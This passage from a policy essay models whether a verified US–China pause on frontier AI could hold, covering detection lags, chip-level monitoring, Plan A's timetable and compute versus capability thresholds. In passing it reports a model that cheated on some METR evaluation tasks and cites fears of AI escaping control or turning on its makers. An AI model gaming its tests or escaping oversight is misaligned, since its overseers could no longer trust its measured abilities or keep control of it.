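Most of these gaps would be smaller if inspectors had more access, but governments have good reasons to refuse it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020), quoted in Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that an inspector has to see enough to confirm compliance, but may also see weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in an arms race or a war. Coe and Vaynman think this is an important reason why arms control is rare.

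The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from anything else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large AI cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter it may serve many purposes, including commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and the armed forces, all at the same time. An inspector checking that one run had stayed below the limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its compute and how its leading laboratory works.

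Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The two sides needed on-site inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty, or how much spying, a government would accept, and neither came from technical experts. The talks had other difficulties too, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

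A little algebra makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that each unit of access gives the inspecting state an amount e of evidence about compliance and leaks an amount l of secrets. The inspecting state demands evidence E in total, so it needs at least E/e units of access. The inspected state will tolerate leaks of L in total, so it accepts at most L/l. An agreement is possible only if

E/e ≤ L/l.

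In the 1963 test ban talks, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. To close that gap through better methods alone, each inspection would have had to leak less than half as much sensitive information while providing the same amount of evidence.

Daley argues that a technically stronger monitor can narrow the room for agreement, and the formula shows how. Suppose the inspecting state needs four units of access and the other side will accept up to five. Agreement is possible. New software for analysing the data then doubles the evidence each unit yields but triples the information it leaks. The inspecting state now needs only two units, but the other side will accept no more than 1.67, so agreement is no longer possible. Daley thinks AI makes this more likely, because software that can spot a forbidden run in a stream of data can also infer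 a laboratory's schedule from the same data. A government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data years later with better tools.

Domestic politics can raise E as well. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the most worrying ones. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with underwater data centres or distributed training. Satisfying them would require giving inspectors more access, which would revive the fear of spying. Daley sees this as a loop, in which improving one part of verification makes another worse.

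He shows that this could happen, but he gives no case in which it did. The 1963 talks failed because the instruments were too weak and neither government would make up the difference, not because the instruments had improved. In another of his examples, which points the other way, an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used some of their ideas. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI in much shorter cycles. He also wants monitoring systems whose data the inspected state can check, so that it knows what they collected and passed on.

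Daley also assumes that both sides want a warning system. He writes that if one of them expects a lead to become permanent, it has no reason to join, because a warning would weaken its advantage.

### Chips that report as they run

Daley's most practical concern is that monitors may discover a run only after the state has trained and copied the model, when they provide "information, not a warning". Hardware-enabled guarantees could shorten the delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a small extra processor housed with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could let others verify what the chip has done and will do. If it reported only whether the chip had kept to the rules, it would also reveal less than an inspector with access to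 the whole building.

Such devices could bring the detection lag close to zero. If the processors reported every day, the other side would discover a secret run on 100,000 registered chips when it was about 0.3 per cent complete. It could then resume its own training at once, and the defector would have gained a day. With so short a lag, cheating in the repeated game yielded less than half as much as keeping the limit. Aarne and Petrie model comprehensive agreements of this kind and conclude that they could be stable given reasonable parameters, though in their model each side can only comply or cheat.

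The devices report only on the chips that carry them. A hidden site with older or smuggled chips would send no reports, so the chip inventory would matter as much as before. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments would have to register and manage existing stocks of ordinary chips.

A state might also tamper with the devices. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a state slipped in n compromised devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

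1 − 0.999^n.

The chance of finding at least one compromised device is 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them, and above 99 per cent if there are 5,000. A state that needed thousands of compromised chips for a large run would very probably be caught, assuming the examination recognised a compromised device. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from the system may require only one such device, and the chance of finding it is 1 in 1,000.

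Each side would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the American National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They discuss designs in which each bloc supplies its own processor and the device locks unless the two agree. They think it may be feasible to double the security overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the cost.

Daily reports would also reveal more than yearly ones. Daley objects that even a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Researchers have shown that they can measure and reduce such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has yet tested this against a hostile government.

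Whether a paused AI developer could resume at once if its rival cheated also depends on what it had kept. Unlike a government that had given up its biological weapons, it would still have its chips, but it would also need its staff, its data and permission to start. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which the devices only verify from agreements in which they enforce a set of rules. Enforcement would make cheating harder, but it could also block the victim's response. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to protect against abuse. If lifting a restriction also required several parties' approval, and the cheat were one of those whose approval was necessary, the victim could detect the breach within a day and still be locked out of its own chips.

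## A pause between a leader and a follower whose computing power keeps growing

In the repeated game, a side that discovered a breach could always retaliate in the next round. This assumption fit trench warfare, where a rifle grenade left the other battalion almost as strong as before. But if a secret AI project produced a model that gave its owner a decisive advantage, the other side might have no useful way to retaliate. A pause also becomes riskier over time if governments stop improving their models while chip factories keep running, because a government that breaks the agreement in its third year can do so with far more computing power than it had at the start.

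### A breach that may win for good

Suppose that a cheat collects T for one round before the other side finds out. With probability q the cheat has by then won a decisive advantage, which pays W in every later round. Otherwise the lead is too small to matter, both sides race, and the cheat collects P. Adding up the rounds as before, keeping the limit pays at least as well when

(1 − δ)T + δ[qW + (1 − q)P] ≤ R.

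With the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9) and W = 10, the left-hand side is 1.4 + 8.1q, so restraint is the better choice only while q, the chance of a decisive win, stays below about 0.20. Above that, the bargain fails even if the victim finds out after a single round. With no chance of a decisive win, the same bargain survived a detection lag of six rounds.

If detection takes k rounds, δ^k replaces δ in the formula. The table gives the highest q at which restraint is still the better choice.

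| Value of a decisive win, W | Detection after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 31% | 6% |
| 10 | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 20 | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The table treats q and the lag as independent, but a longer lag also gives the cheat more time to win, so q would rise as the tolerable level fell. If q reaches 1, P drops out of the formula, as it did for Morrow's army one victory from the end of a war, and no threat of retaliation can change the decision. The formula also assumes that a government that shows restraint is sure to receive R. A government that expected its rival to cheat first would value restraint at less than 3 and would cheat at a lower q.

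### Plan A's long pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, its scenario of a verified slowdown. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

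*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, tests whether such a plan could hold. In its summary of the timetable, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop improving frontier models in 2035, when the models match top human experts, and start again in 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, set out four principles in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. Governments should slow research to buy time, make companies publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible in case the deal collapses. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could check. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs stayed in constant contact while the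 Soviets spied on the atomic bomb project. He and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

Under the plan, compute keeps growing while governments hold back new algorithms. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a post listing the plan's open questions, one author defended this choice by arguing that algorithms spread to secret projects and chips do not. The post also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn them over to the research the deal had prevented if the rules broke down.

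### How compute shortens the response window

Gan models Davidson's worry with a specific timeline, in which the follower is six months behind the leader. Compute doubles every six months in both countries, but extra compute has diminishing returns in research, so each country's research capacity doubles only once a year. The model runs from when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering to when they surpass human scientists in every field, which would take the leader 18 months at full speed.

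The follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. It fades as the gap narrows, because less remains to learn. Suppose that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. The follower then draws level after

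lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u,

with the lead measured in months. When u is 3.9 the multiplier is 2, so the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. When the follower learns nothing from the leader, the multiplier is 1.

A leader that paused alone could therefore wait 12 months before the follower overtook it. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same as long as both comply. But the follower's compute keeps growing, so the later it starts cheating, the faster it closes the gap. Closing it takes 12 months if the follower cheats from the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

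A fixed standard of inspection can therefore stop working as the pause goes on. Inspectors who always found a breach within ten months would be in time if the follower cheated at the start. If it began cheating a year later, they could find out more than a month after it had caught up with the leader. In 1989, American officials assessing the START nuclear treaty distinguished between gathering information and having countermeasures ready in time.

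### What deterrence costs

Gan gives each country a payoff so that the response window can be used to test the agreement. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control of the outcome is worth 4. If both countries pause or both develop, they split control equally, so each share is worth 2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one develops and 40 per cent if both do. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. In the notation of the repeated game, mutual restraint gives R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout, in which one country develops while the other pauses, gives T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

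| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In this model, a breakout that nobody finds in time is final, or "absorbing". The cheat gets 3.2 and the victim gets 0.6, even if the breakout is discovered later. If monitors do find it in time, the victim restarts its research and both countries get the payoff of a race. Gan made breakouts final to keep the game small. The two governments choose once, at a public review date, and cannot apologise, renegotiate or punish each other afterwards, whereas soldiers in the trenches did so repeatedly.

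Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitors would make against an active breakout, and let w be the response window in months. The monitors then find the breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Comparing the cheat's expected payoff with R shows that a government is deterred when

1 − e^(−mw) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the same fraction as in the lag formula for the trenches. Here the chance of discovery in time must be at least that fraction, whereas in the trenches the weight of the rounds left after discovery had to be. With Gan's payoffs the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. Solving for m gives m ≥ 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the minimum monitoring required.

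The deal must also leave both governments better off than a race would. Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27, and before that loss the deal is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than a race, so neither country accepts an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. That maximum deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
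|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Gan's agreement lasts until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

Deterrence in this sense gives less protection than it may seem to. Once the chance of discovery reaches 32 per cent, a government that weighs the odds gains nothing by cheating, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even cutting that chance of success to 50 per cent at the start of the pause would take 0.0578 findings a month, slightly more than either country would pay for.

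### How far to trust the date

The date moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never holds |
| Two months' delay before the victim can restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubling every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
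| Leader expected to win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Follower with as much compute, still six months behind | Never holds |

At half the cost, the agreement does not break down at month 31.8. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so a follower who cheated after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

Gan does not present these dates as forecasts. The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The model also fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may end at month 12.4. Racing remains a stable outcome throughout, so the dates show only how long cooperation could last.

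Gan's most important caveat is that the leader can still finish first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's paused models, but the leader restarts and finishes at month 39.6, ahead of the follower. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. A breakout therefore helps the follower in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before either side finishes.

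Gan's follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. For China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, cited earlier, to be 1.7 per cent of the American stock, the United States would need about 165 million, roughly eight times the number of frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Unless the estimates of Chinese compute are far too high, a China using all its chips would do much more of its own research than Gan's follower does. When Gan raises the follower's own research to 42 per cent of the leader's speed, which takes about a sixth of the leader's compute, the agreement ends at month 2.5.

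A secret project could not use all of China's chips, however. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Gan's follower is about that size, but Gan's result depends on the follower's research capacity growing, and a secret project would not benefit from the growth of declared data centres. If the cheat had only the chips it hid before the deal, its catch-up time would not shrink. A government that seized its declared data centres would benefit from all their growth, but its rival would notice very quickly. Gan's example combines the secrecy of a hidden project with the growing compute of an open one, which probably makes the agreement look more fragile than it would be against either.

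### If the deal collapses in the open

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) argues that an open breakdown of the deal is a bigger and more neglected risk than a covert project. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if it collapsed after some years of compute growth, the two sides could race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before the deal.

Plan A would also bring the rivals closer together, since it deliberately lets other countries catch up. Gan treats equals separately, because a country that is level with its rival takes the lead as soon as it cheats. Suppose instead that a breakout wins only when it has made as much progress as a full-speed project makes in its first 12 months. After d months of pause, growing compute cuts the time needed for that progress to

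12 log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

The formula gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years. At the end of Plan A's five-year pause (d = 60), it gives about 16 days, or about two and a half months if compute doubled once a year instead of twice. Daily reports from chips might reveal a breach well within 16 days, but a laboratory that had done no frontier research for five years could hardly restart in the days left.

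To undo the growth in computing power, Kokotajlo wants both sides to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down, so that any race would start from roughly the compute of 2029. He and his co-authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction". It would lengthen the response window only if the destruction happened at the moment the deal collapsed. A government that had just started a breakout would be very unlikely to destroy its own chips, so its rival would need a way to destroy them.

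Davidson's objection suggests a different version of the plan, in which governments limit compute directly. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that such a limit would be easier to enforce. But research would then have to advance through better algorithms, which a hidden project could copy.

### Do leads compound?

The value of breaking out of a pause depends on whether a small lead grows. The argument that it does is that AI will take over AI research, so a developer can use each model to build the next one faster. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he complains that the companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's.

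Gan's calibration shows how strong that effect could be. The same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning, so the leader needs 15 months for the first half of the 0-to-1 capability scale and three for the second. If a follower stays exactly six months behind, its capability would be 0.06 below the leader's at the start, 0.20 below after a year and 0.71 below when the leader finishes. The difference in what the two sides' models can do therefore grows about twelvefold while the lead stays at six months.

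A follower that relies on imitation, however, may slow down when the leader does. Kokotajlo thinks this would happen to Chinese developers if American ones slowed, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. A leader that relied on secrecy would have to limit the spread, or diffusion, of its methods. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by only 1.3 months. Plan A would instead spread methods by requiring companies to publish their research.

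Commercial leads have also changed hands quickly. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that private companies' decisions were shifting the competitive balance within weeks and months, not years. He expects the pace to increase as AI contributes more to research. That would let a leader pull away faster, but also let a rival with a better method overtake it faster.

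Estimates of the lead between countries are less certain than their use in models suggests. The six months in Gan's example come from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the gap is between four and eight months. Combined with a catch-up time of 12 months, that range implies that diffusion supplies 58 to 94 per cent of the follower's progress. Gan describes this share as an implication of the model, not a measurement. A short lead today would not prove that leads will stay short, because the argument for compounding concerns research that AI systems do largely by themselves. So far, compounding has a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence, and a government could reasonably set q close to zero or well above it.

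### What a lead could do to a nuclear power

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would allow one nuclear power to conquer another. In his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, he says nuclear weapons matter because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. More soldiers, more factories or a richer economy do not change that, and Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he uses to mean anything from present systems to superintelligence, would not either.

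To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once or to build an almost perfect defence. Destroying them all would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The rival could also multiply decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop the rival from smuggling bombs into the country or releasing them from underwater drones near a port.

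Fearon concedes that better targeting could help a state seize marginal territory, and he cites a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan as a worrying case. He also concedes that a large advantage in cyber attack could help conventional operations for a time. His argument fails, he admits, if AI makes reliable mind control possible, though he thinks such a power would cause worse problems than a lost deterrent. He leaves aside the danger of AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

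If he is right, one nuclear power would gain much less from a decisive win over another than the racing argument assumes. In the table for the repeated game, lowering W from 100 to 5 raises the highest chance of winning at which the bargain still holds from 1.8 to 44 per cent, provided that the victim finds out after one round. But his argument covers only invasion and coercion over vital interests. A government might still value a lead in research, espionage or markets, which the nuclear threat would do little to prevent.

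Fearon is slightly less worried about states using AI to make chemical and biological weapons than about individuals and small groups doing so, partly because states can deter one another from using such weapons. He cites Morrow's *Order Within Anarchy* on poison gas in the Second World War to support this.

Governments might still act as though a lead were decisive. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps adds that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have progressed, and she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. A pause would lengthen that period, and checks on compute would remove only part of the uncertainty.

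### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption that Fearon rejects, supposing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments know this. They argue that racing would therefore be foolish, for three reasons. A rival would have a reason to attack the project before it finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people who commanded it could overturn their own country's political system.

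They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side most prefers mutual restraint, so R is greater than T, and it races only because it expects the other to race. In the lag formula, (T − R)/(T − P) then becomes negative, so restraint is the better choice at any detection lag, as long as each side believes the other will hold back. Monitoring then has to reassure governments rather than deter them, which should require less monitoring.

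Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, but a modestly higher risk of catastrophe would turn it into a trust dilemma. If p is the risk of catastrophe when one country breaks out alone, the payoff from a successful breakout is 5(1 − p) − 0.8. Gan sets p at 20 per cent, which gives 3.2. The payoff falls below the 2.5 from mutual restraint once p exceeds 34 per cent. Much of the disagreement about the game is therefore about how dangerous a rushed project would be to the country running it. Kokotajlo, who thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on their makers under present conditions, should see a trust dilemma, whereas a government confident in its engineers would see a prisoner's dilemma.

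The two governments may disagree about p. If one sees a trust dilemma and the other a prisoner's dilemma, the first will be more cautious but still has to deter the second. Katzke and Futerman's third danger, the concentration of power, may not restrain the people who matter most. Katzke and Futerman treat states as single actors that want to survive, but a ruler who expected to command the system might see concentrated power as a gain.

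Their optimism about verification is also open to dispute. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. If so, the conflict between access and secrecy would return, and the trust dilemma would be harder to resolve than its payoffs suggest.

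Fear of catastrophe also works against reciprocity, because the more dangerous a race looks, the less believable a threat to restart one becomes. With Gan's payoffs, and with p still at 20 per cent, a victim that discovers a breakout gains by restarting only if the risk of catastrophe in a race is below 53 per cent. Above that, as the rival knows, the victim does better to let it go ahead.

Gan found the same problem after replacing the assumed risks with those from the simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At the start of the pause the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In a milder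 version, with a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the agreement ends at month 0.1.

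## Where the line lies: thresholds for frontier AI

Gan's model assumes that monitors who find a breakout recognise it as one. In practice, two governments could share all their data and still disagree about whether a training run had broken their agreement. In the trenches, a shell fired at the wrong hour was a clear violation, but violations in AI development are not as obvious. Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, while AI companies have based theirs on tests of what the finished model can do.

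### What an unclear line costs

If the line is unclear, the victim may miss a real breach or punish lawful conduct. Let c be the chance per round that the victim recognises a real breach, and f the chance per round that it mistakes lawful conduct for one. Suppose that after either a recognised breach or a false alarm, both sides abandon the limit for good and collect P.

Until then, a side that keeps the limit earns R − P more per round than it would in a race, and a cheat earns T − P more. An extra payoff x that ends with chance p in each round is worth x/(1 − δ + δp) in total. Keeping the limit therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

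(1 − δ + δc)/(1 − δ + δf) ≥ (T − P)/(R − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9 as before, the table gives the lowest c at which the bargain holds.

| Chance per round of a false accusation, f | Lowest c when T = 5 | Lowest c when T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% |
| 5% | 21% | 53% |
| 10% | 31% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% | Never holds |
| 40% | 91% | Never holds |

False accusations do so much damage because a government that expects its rival to accuse it sooner or later, whatever it does, has less to lose by cheating. The formula overstates the damage if the two sides can forgive a mistake, as soldiers in the trenches often did. Applying the formula to AI is an inference, but it helps compare the candidate lines, since a good line keeps c high and f low.

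### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. These laws impose duties such as managing risks and reporting serious incidents, but none bans a model for exceeding its threshold. A badly placed threshold therefore means some paperwork for a developer, whereas in an agreement between rivals it could set off a race.

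Legislators like compute thresholds because they are easy to state and check. A developer has to reserve its chips in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations a training run will take and cannot cross the threshold by accident. This matters because Lamberth and Scharre point out that states find it harder to keep rules they can easily break by accident. Outside monitors can also estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

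A compute limit stands in for the dangerous abilities that governments actually worry about. Cold War negotiators used a similar shortcut. They could not see nuclear warheads from outside, so several treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever the missiles carried. This worked because a missile able to carry a warhead could still carry one ten years later, whereas the relation between compute and ability is much less stable.

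Nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^26 operations, and European and American legislators chose thresholds a factor of ten apart for much the same purpose. Lamberth and Scharre contrast the rule "no gas", which everybody understood, with a rule of "No AI", which would leave people arguing over what qualifies. A compute limit avoids that argument but raises a smaller one about which operations count. The European law includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, and California's includes later fine-tuning. A government that wanted to keep training past the limit could describe the second half of a run as a new model, much as Germany argued that its gas cylinders were not projectiles.

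### How a compute line drifts

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute used for the largest models doubled about every ten months between 2010 and 2022. At that pace, a threshold set at the size of the world's largest training run would, 33 months later, cover runs a tenth the size of the largest. It would then apply to many ordinary models, giving rivals more lawful activity to dispute.

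Better algorithms have the opposite effect, letting dangerous models fall below the threshold. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. The table applies that rate to an ability that at first takes 10^26 operations, and also shows how long two of the hidden sites described earlier would need.

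| Months later | Operations needed | Site of 10,000 chips | Site of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 292 days | 8 years |
| 9 | 5 × 10^25 | 146 days | 4 years |
| 18 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 73 days | 2 years |
| 30 | 10^25 | 29 days | 292 days |

The dates are rough because image recognition may be a poor guide to language models. But even at half the estimated rate, developers could reach the original ability within a limit of 10^26 long before Plan A's pause ended.

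Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the better model. It attributed this to OpenAI having learned to get more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, than from a larger initial training run. If the United States and China had agreed in the spring of 2025 that nobody would exceed the compute of GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 without breaking the agreement, and a Chinese government monitoring only compute would have had no grounds for complaint. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and the next generation to use more compute again. Training compute is therefore still some indication of a model's ability, but a rival could not rely on it in any particular year.

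Distillation weakens the compute threshold further. A small model trained on a large model's answers picks up much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to deal with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That closes the gap only for someone who can establish where the training data came from, which is harder to detect than a data centre's cooling plant.

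A state might also acquire a model without training one, through theft or a leak, and a limit on training would not prevent this. Lamberth and Scharre note that Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, which soon leaked onto a public message board. They suggest that governments may have to pair export controls on chips with controls on trained models.

As Daley pointed out, a limit on training also fails to cover the compute a model uses when it runs. In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre could reasonably call training the best point of control, because running a finished model took far less compute than training it. With reasoning models, two developers with identical training runs may have systems that perform quite differently in practice, because one has more chips to run its model on.

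### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems because it depends on what a model can do, so it applies equally to distilled, stolen and efficient models. However, it is hard to find out whether a model has crossed it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has two main levels, High and Critical. In its 2025 edition, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction. Deciding what counts as "many" or "well-defended" takes judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, and in September it designated the model Critical.

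For some weeks, OpenAI did not know which side of its own line the model was on, even though it had built the model and could test it freely. An agreement would have to specify who bears the burden of such doubt. If it banned only models that had demonstrably crossed the line, a cheat could claim that no one had yet shown a crossing, and c would be low. If it banned every model whose developer could not rule out a crossing, it would treat some harmless models as violations, and f would be high. A foreign government would have found it even harder to judge the model, since it would have had only OpenAI's word for the test results.

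Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI could test Astra only once the model, or an early version of it, existed. A developer can promise not to start a training run above a set number of operations, but it cannot be sure that a run will not produce a forbidden ability. By the time a test finds that ability, the compliant rival faces a trained model that the other side can copy. Lamberth and Scharre describe a similar weakness in inspections of military software, which a state can update once the inspectors have left. A developer could likewise improve a model after submitting it for testing, or test it carelessly and honestly report a low score.

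Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when AI causes a sustained doubling in the speed of progress. This is close to what a rival would fear most, a laboratory pulling away from the others. To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which it cannot observe directly.

Requiring "sustained" acceleration means that one unusually fast quarter doesn't count, but it also delays confirmation. If Anthropic needed six months of data, it would have made a year's progress by then and gained six months on a rival still working at the old speed. That is about the whole American lead over China, by the AI Futures Project's estimate. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar test for self-improvement, which required a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. After three months at that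 speed, a laboratory would have gained a year on one still working at the old rate. Both tests suit a company deciding when to tighten its own security, but rivals using either one as an agreed limit could confirm a breach only after the violator had begun to benefit from it.

Even a well-designed test can fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

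The figure is lowest if a cheated task counts as a failure and highest if it counts as a success. There is a case for either, since a model that games a test has not shown that it can do the work, but finding a way round the rules is one of the abilities that worry people. If an agreement banned models with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week, one of METR's figures would put GPT-5.6 Sol well inside the limit and two would put it outside. Each government could pick a figure from the same published test to support the position it already held. Morrow called this self-interested interpretation, and here it would not require misreading the text.

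The gap between the figures is also large compared with the rate of progress. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to a year and a half of development, three times the lead that the rivals would be arguing about. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so its two higher figures are weak evidence about the model. But a threshold meant to stop the most dangerous systems would probably fall in that range.

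### Bright lines or graded responses

Lamberth and Scharre favour simple rules, based on their review of past arms control. In war, states have generally kept complete bans on a weapon better than rules that allowed it in some circumstances. The bans on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions covered every use, while the rules on submarines and bombing, which allowed some attacks and not others, collapsed. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier version of the argument published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that an ambiguous agreement can lead gradually to widespread use.

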